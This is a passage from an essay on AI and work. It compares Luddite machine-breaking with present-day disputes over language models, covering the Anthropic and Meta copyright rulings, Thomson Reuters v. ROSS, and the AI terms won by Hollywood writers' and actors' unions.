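Employees often have no say in which model they use or what they use it for. The writer Cory Doctorow distinguishes between a "centaur", a person whom a machine helps, and a "reverse centaur", a person who has to serve the machine. One of his examples is a hospital that buys software to read scans. Radiologists who still read every scan and use the software as a second opinion are centaurs, and the hospital's costs go up. If the hospital instead dismisses most of its radiologists and has the rest approve the software's diagnoses at high speed, those who remain are reverse centaurs, and Doctorow thinks their real job is to take the blame for the software's mistakes.

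Jarred Sumner was a centaur because he decided how Claude should rewrite his own program. A translator who corrects machine drafts at a reduced rate is closer to a reverse centaur. Many workers fall in between. In a study by He and colleagues, for example, engineers had to double their output with AI but could use the tools as much as they liked.

The Lancashire rioters could tell a factory jenny from a domestic one by counting spindles. Nobody can sort language models this way, because a freelancer can use the same model at home that an employer uses to set the pace of work in an office. Workers who object to the second use have to challenge the employer's terms, as the knitters did at Bulwell.

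### Models trained on their rivals' work

Companies train language models on books, articles and code, including the work of people who now compete with the models. Many authors regard this as theft. In the United States the dispute depends mainly on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's market.

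The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on their books was fair use, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 a book. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91 per cent of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge rejected arguments that the settlement was too small.

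The settlement is the largest known in American copyright history, but it paid authors for piracy, not for training. A company that buys and scans a copy of each book could rely on Alsup's ruling and pay authors nothing beyond the price of the book.

Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, Meta, in a similar case that June. Crowell & Moring's *AI Companies Prevail in Path Breaking Decisions on Fair Use* points out that the two judges reasoned differently. They disagreed most about an argument much like the mass-production one. Chhabria thought a model could damage the market for books by flooding it with competing text, and that training without permission would often be illegal for this reason. He ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced good evidence of such damage. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting to schools teaching children to write well because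 those children might write competing books. The comparison is weak on scale, because no pupil can write thousands of books a day.

The first American appeal court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the AI company, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. A start-up called ROSS wanted to build its own search tool. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions in them. In September 2026 the court held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. ROSS had meant to compete directly with Westlaw,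 and some law firms had switched to ROSS.

Madigan (2026) gives the copyright owners' view of the ruling in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The ruling probably matters less for language models than Madigan's title suggests, because ROSS's tool only found passages in existing judgments and wrote nothing new, and because the decision does not bind the courts in California, where Alsup and Chhabria sat. But the ruling's emphasis on competition could help authors who can show that a model has cost them sales.

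The winner was Thomson Reuters, which owns the headnotes, not the editors who wrote them. Thomson Reuters had itself used the headnotes to train an AI search tool. Copyright gives control to whoever owns a work, usually the employer if an employee made it. Doctorow opposes a new right to control AI training because he expects publishers and studios to make artists sign it over. He would rather strengthen artists' bargaining power. His objection applies less to novelists, who usually keep their copyright and could at least ask for a share of any licence fee.

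### What machine-breaking won

Machine-breaking sometimes delayed the spread of new machines for years. In Somerset, protests in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies from spreading until the end of the 1780s. In Wiltshire in 1802, shearmen, who did the same work as the Yorkshire croppers, went on strike, burned mills and threatened the owners. Griffin says that pay rose temporarily in some places and that most manufacturers did not adopt the new finishing machines for several years. Hobsbawm quotes petitioners in 1816 who recalled that Trowbridge had no such machines during the war and complained that their number was now "Increasing Every Day".

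Hobsbawm thinks the farm labourers of 1830 did best of all. They smashed threshing machines across southern England. They soon lost the pay rises they had won, but the machines did not return on anything like the old scale. Some farmers, though, had never much wanted the machines. At Hindon in Wiltshire, an official reported that farmers were leaving them out for the crowds to break. Hobsbawm admits he can't tell how much of the success was due to the labourers and how much to such employers.

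The threat of damage could also protect pay, even if no one carried it out. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that he did not think mine owners in the north-east could cut wages without risking the destruction of the mines and their machinery.

Participants risked severe punishment to win these gains. The authorities hanged Thomas Helliker, a teenage apprentice, for his alleged part in the Wiltshire attacks. After the riots of 1830 they hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. Griffin attributes the end of organised machine-breaking in the clothing trades to repression and to the factories' strength, which the attacks could not seriously weaken.

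Peaceful methods often did no better at the time. Lancashire weavers won a 20 per cent rise by striking in 1808 and lost it when trade slackened in 1810. Unions were also illegal until 1824.

Later unions mostly stopped trying to keep machines out. From the 1840s, and more widely from the 1890s, they tried to "capture" the machines, as Hobsbawm puts it, by insisting that employers run them with union members on union terms. Newspaper printers did this with typesetting machines. In 1974, the New York printers' union agreed to let *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* computerize in return for lifetime jobs for its existing members. The deal protected those printers very well but did nothing for people who had hoped to enter the trade later.

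### What Hollywood's unions won

American screenwriters made AI an issue in their 148-day strike in 2023. They worried that a studio could have a model draft a script, then hire a writer to fix it for the price of a rewrite, which is lower than the price of an original. This arrangement is much like post-editing in translation. According to their union, SAG-AFTRA (2023), actors struck for 118 days that year, partly over digital replicas, which are AI copies of a particular performer's face or voice. Video game performers then struck for almost 11 months.

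| Agreement | Terms on AI |
|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | AI text does not count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios can't make writers use AI, and must tell them if material they receive is AI-generated. |
| Writers, 2026 | The 2023 terms continue. A studio must notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates output. The union can ask to discuss the licence, including payment. |
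| Actors, 2023 | Studios need a performer's informed consent to make and use a digital replica, and must pay for it. |
| Actors, 2026 | Studios need a business reason to scan a performer, and can't use a replica to replace a performer during a strike. They say they do not intend to use wholly AI-generated performers in human roles unless this adds "significant additional value". |
| Game performers, 2025 | Companies need consent for digital replicas and must pay for them. Performers can suspend their consent during a strike. |

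The 2023 writers' agreement is the strongest answer so far to the pay cuts that freelancers describe. A studio can still generate a draft, but it gains much less by doing so because it cannot pay the writer who fixes the draft any less. According to Michigan Public (2023), 99 per cent of voting members approved the contract. Brian Merchant, the journalist who defends the Luddites, wrote that humans had won the strike, which he called the first workplace battle between humans and AI.

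The newer terms are weaker. The writers' latest contract gives the union notice of a training licence and a chance to talk, but no veto and no guaranteed payment, according to the WGA (2026) summary. The actors' contract lets the union negotiate when a producer plans to use a synthetic performer, and the producer has to show that the performer would add "significant additional value". The contract does not define that phrase, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* points out, so a studio that saves a great deal of money may well argue that the savings count.

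Both unions reached their 2026 agreements without a strike, the writers within weeks, according to Fortune (2026). They had other priorities too. The writers' health fund was short of money, partly because the industry had fewer jobs, and the studios agreed to put in $280 million more over the contract. Many members will start paying monthly premiums in 2027. Most of the writers' minimum rates rise by 1.5 per cent in the first year and 3 per cent in each of the next three, and the actors' pay rises by 3 per cent a year, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026).

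A rule that protects writers' fees helps only the writers a studio hires. The contracts address this partly through minimum staffing. From 2027, for example, more television series will have to employ two writers besides the showrunner during production. Such a rule protects jobs from both AI and ordinary cost-cutting. The writers' contract runs until May 2030, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). Models may change a great deal before the union can strike over new terms.

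These contracts are still much more reliable than the Nottingham price lists, which collapsed each time some hosiers ignored them. All the main studios bargain together, and if one breaks the terms, the unions can take it to arbitration. It also helped that the writers struck before studios had come to rely on language models. Hobsbawm observed that employers usually brought in machines when trade was good and few workers objected. By the time trade fell off, other people were running the machines, and the original workers had lost their chance to bargain.

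Few other workers could copy the screenwriters, who are legally employees. That status gives the studio ownership of the script but lets the writers bargain as a group. Most novelists and freelance translators are independent contractors, and American competition law generally forbids them to agree on prices.

Laws on AI at work cover more people than union contracts do, but usually require less of employers. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and has banned uses that discriminate. The state still allows employers to replace workers with AI models.

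### Does resistance hold back everyone else?

In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), Merchant argues that the Luddites lost because soldiers and hangings suppressed them, not because they were wrong. In his view, owners decide how to use a machine, and workers are entitled to contest that decision. Acemoglu and Johnson give an economic reason to agree. They blame the slow growth of early industrial wages on a lack of new tasks and bargaining power for workers. According to MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, they expect the same two factors to decide whether workers gain from AI.

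Their argument applies well to the screenwriters, who had both a union and skills the studios needed. But power can also come from scarcity alone, as it did for the hand weavers of the 1790s. A union may struggle to keep wages up for long once a model can do most of its members' work, since the studios would lose less from a strike.

The opposing view is at least as old as the Luddites. In his "Letter to the Luddites" of 1816, the radical journalist William Cobbett wrote that there could be no "solid opposition" to machinery. He argued that an employer who saved wages on one product would spend the money on another, and so employ other people. Robert Skidelsky, in an article for Project Syndicate (2014), describes the orthodox view that machine production was the future and nobody could refuse it. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that for centuries rulers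 blocked machines for fear of unrest, and that Britain industrialised first partly because its government sided with inventors. If he is right, later generations would have stayed poor if the Luddites had succeeded.

Some local evidence suggests that resistance can also harm the resisters. Fear of the Norwich weavers is said to have kept machines out of the city, and competition from Yorkshire, which used more machinery, later put almost the whole East Anglian cloth industry out of work. Yorkshire also had cheap coal, so Norwich might have lost its trade anyway. But a town that refuses a machine can't stop its competitors from using it. A country's film industry has the same problem if studios abroad can make similar films with far fewer people.

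How much the public loses depends on what workers demand. A ban on translation software would take a useful tool away from millions of people. The writers' contract is much less restrictive, because it leaves studios free to use AI and mainly stops them from using it to underpay writers. Viewers lose little from that, even if some films cost slightly more to make.

Cobbett had second thoughts in August 1826, when he rode through Wiltshire and found that the women and girls of the Avon valley had lost all their spinning to factories in nearby towns. In the extracts published as *William Cobbett on the decline of the Old Woollen Towns, 1826* (2017), he says that the principles of his letter were correct but did not apply everywhere. He now argued that a machine that makes a coat with less labour is good only if the people it affects have it at home and themselves "have the profit of it". Instead,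 the factory owners kept the gains, and the valley had to support the women who had lost their work.

A freelance translator with a subscription meets the first of Cobbett's conditions, since she controls the machine and has it at home. She may not meet the second, because her clients and competitors can buy the same subscription. When the model halves the time a job takes, they can push her price down, and the profit from the saved time then goes to the client.
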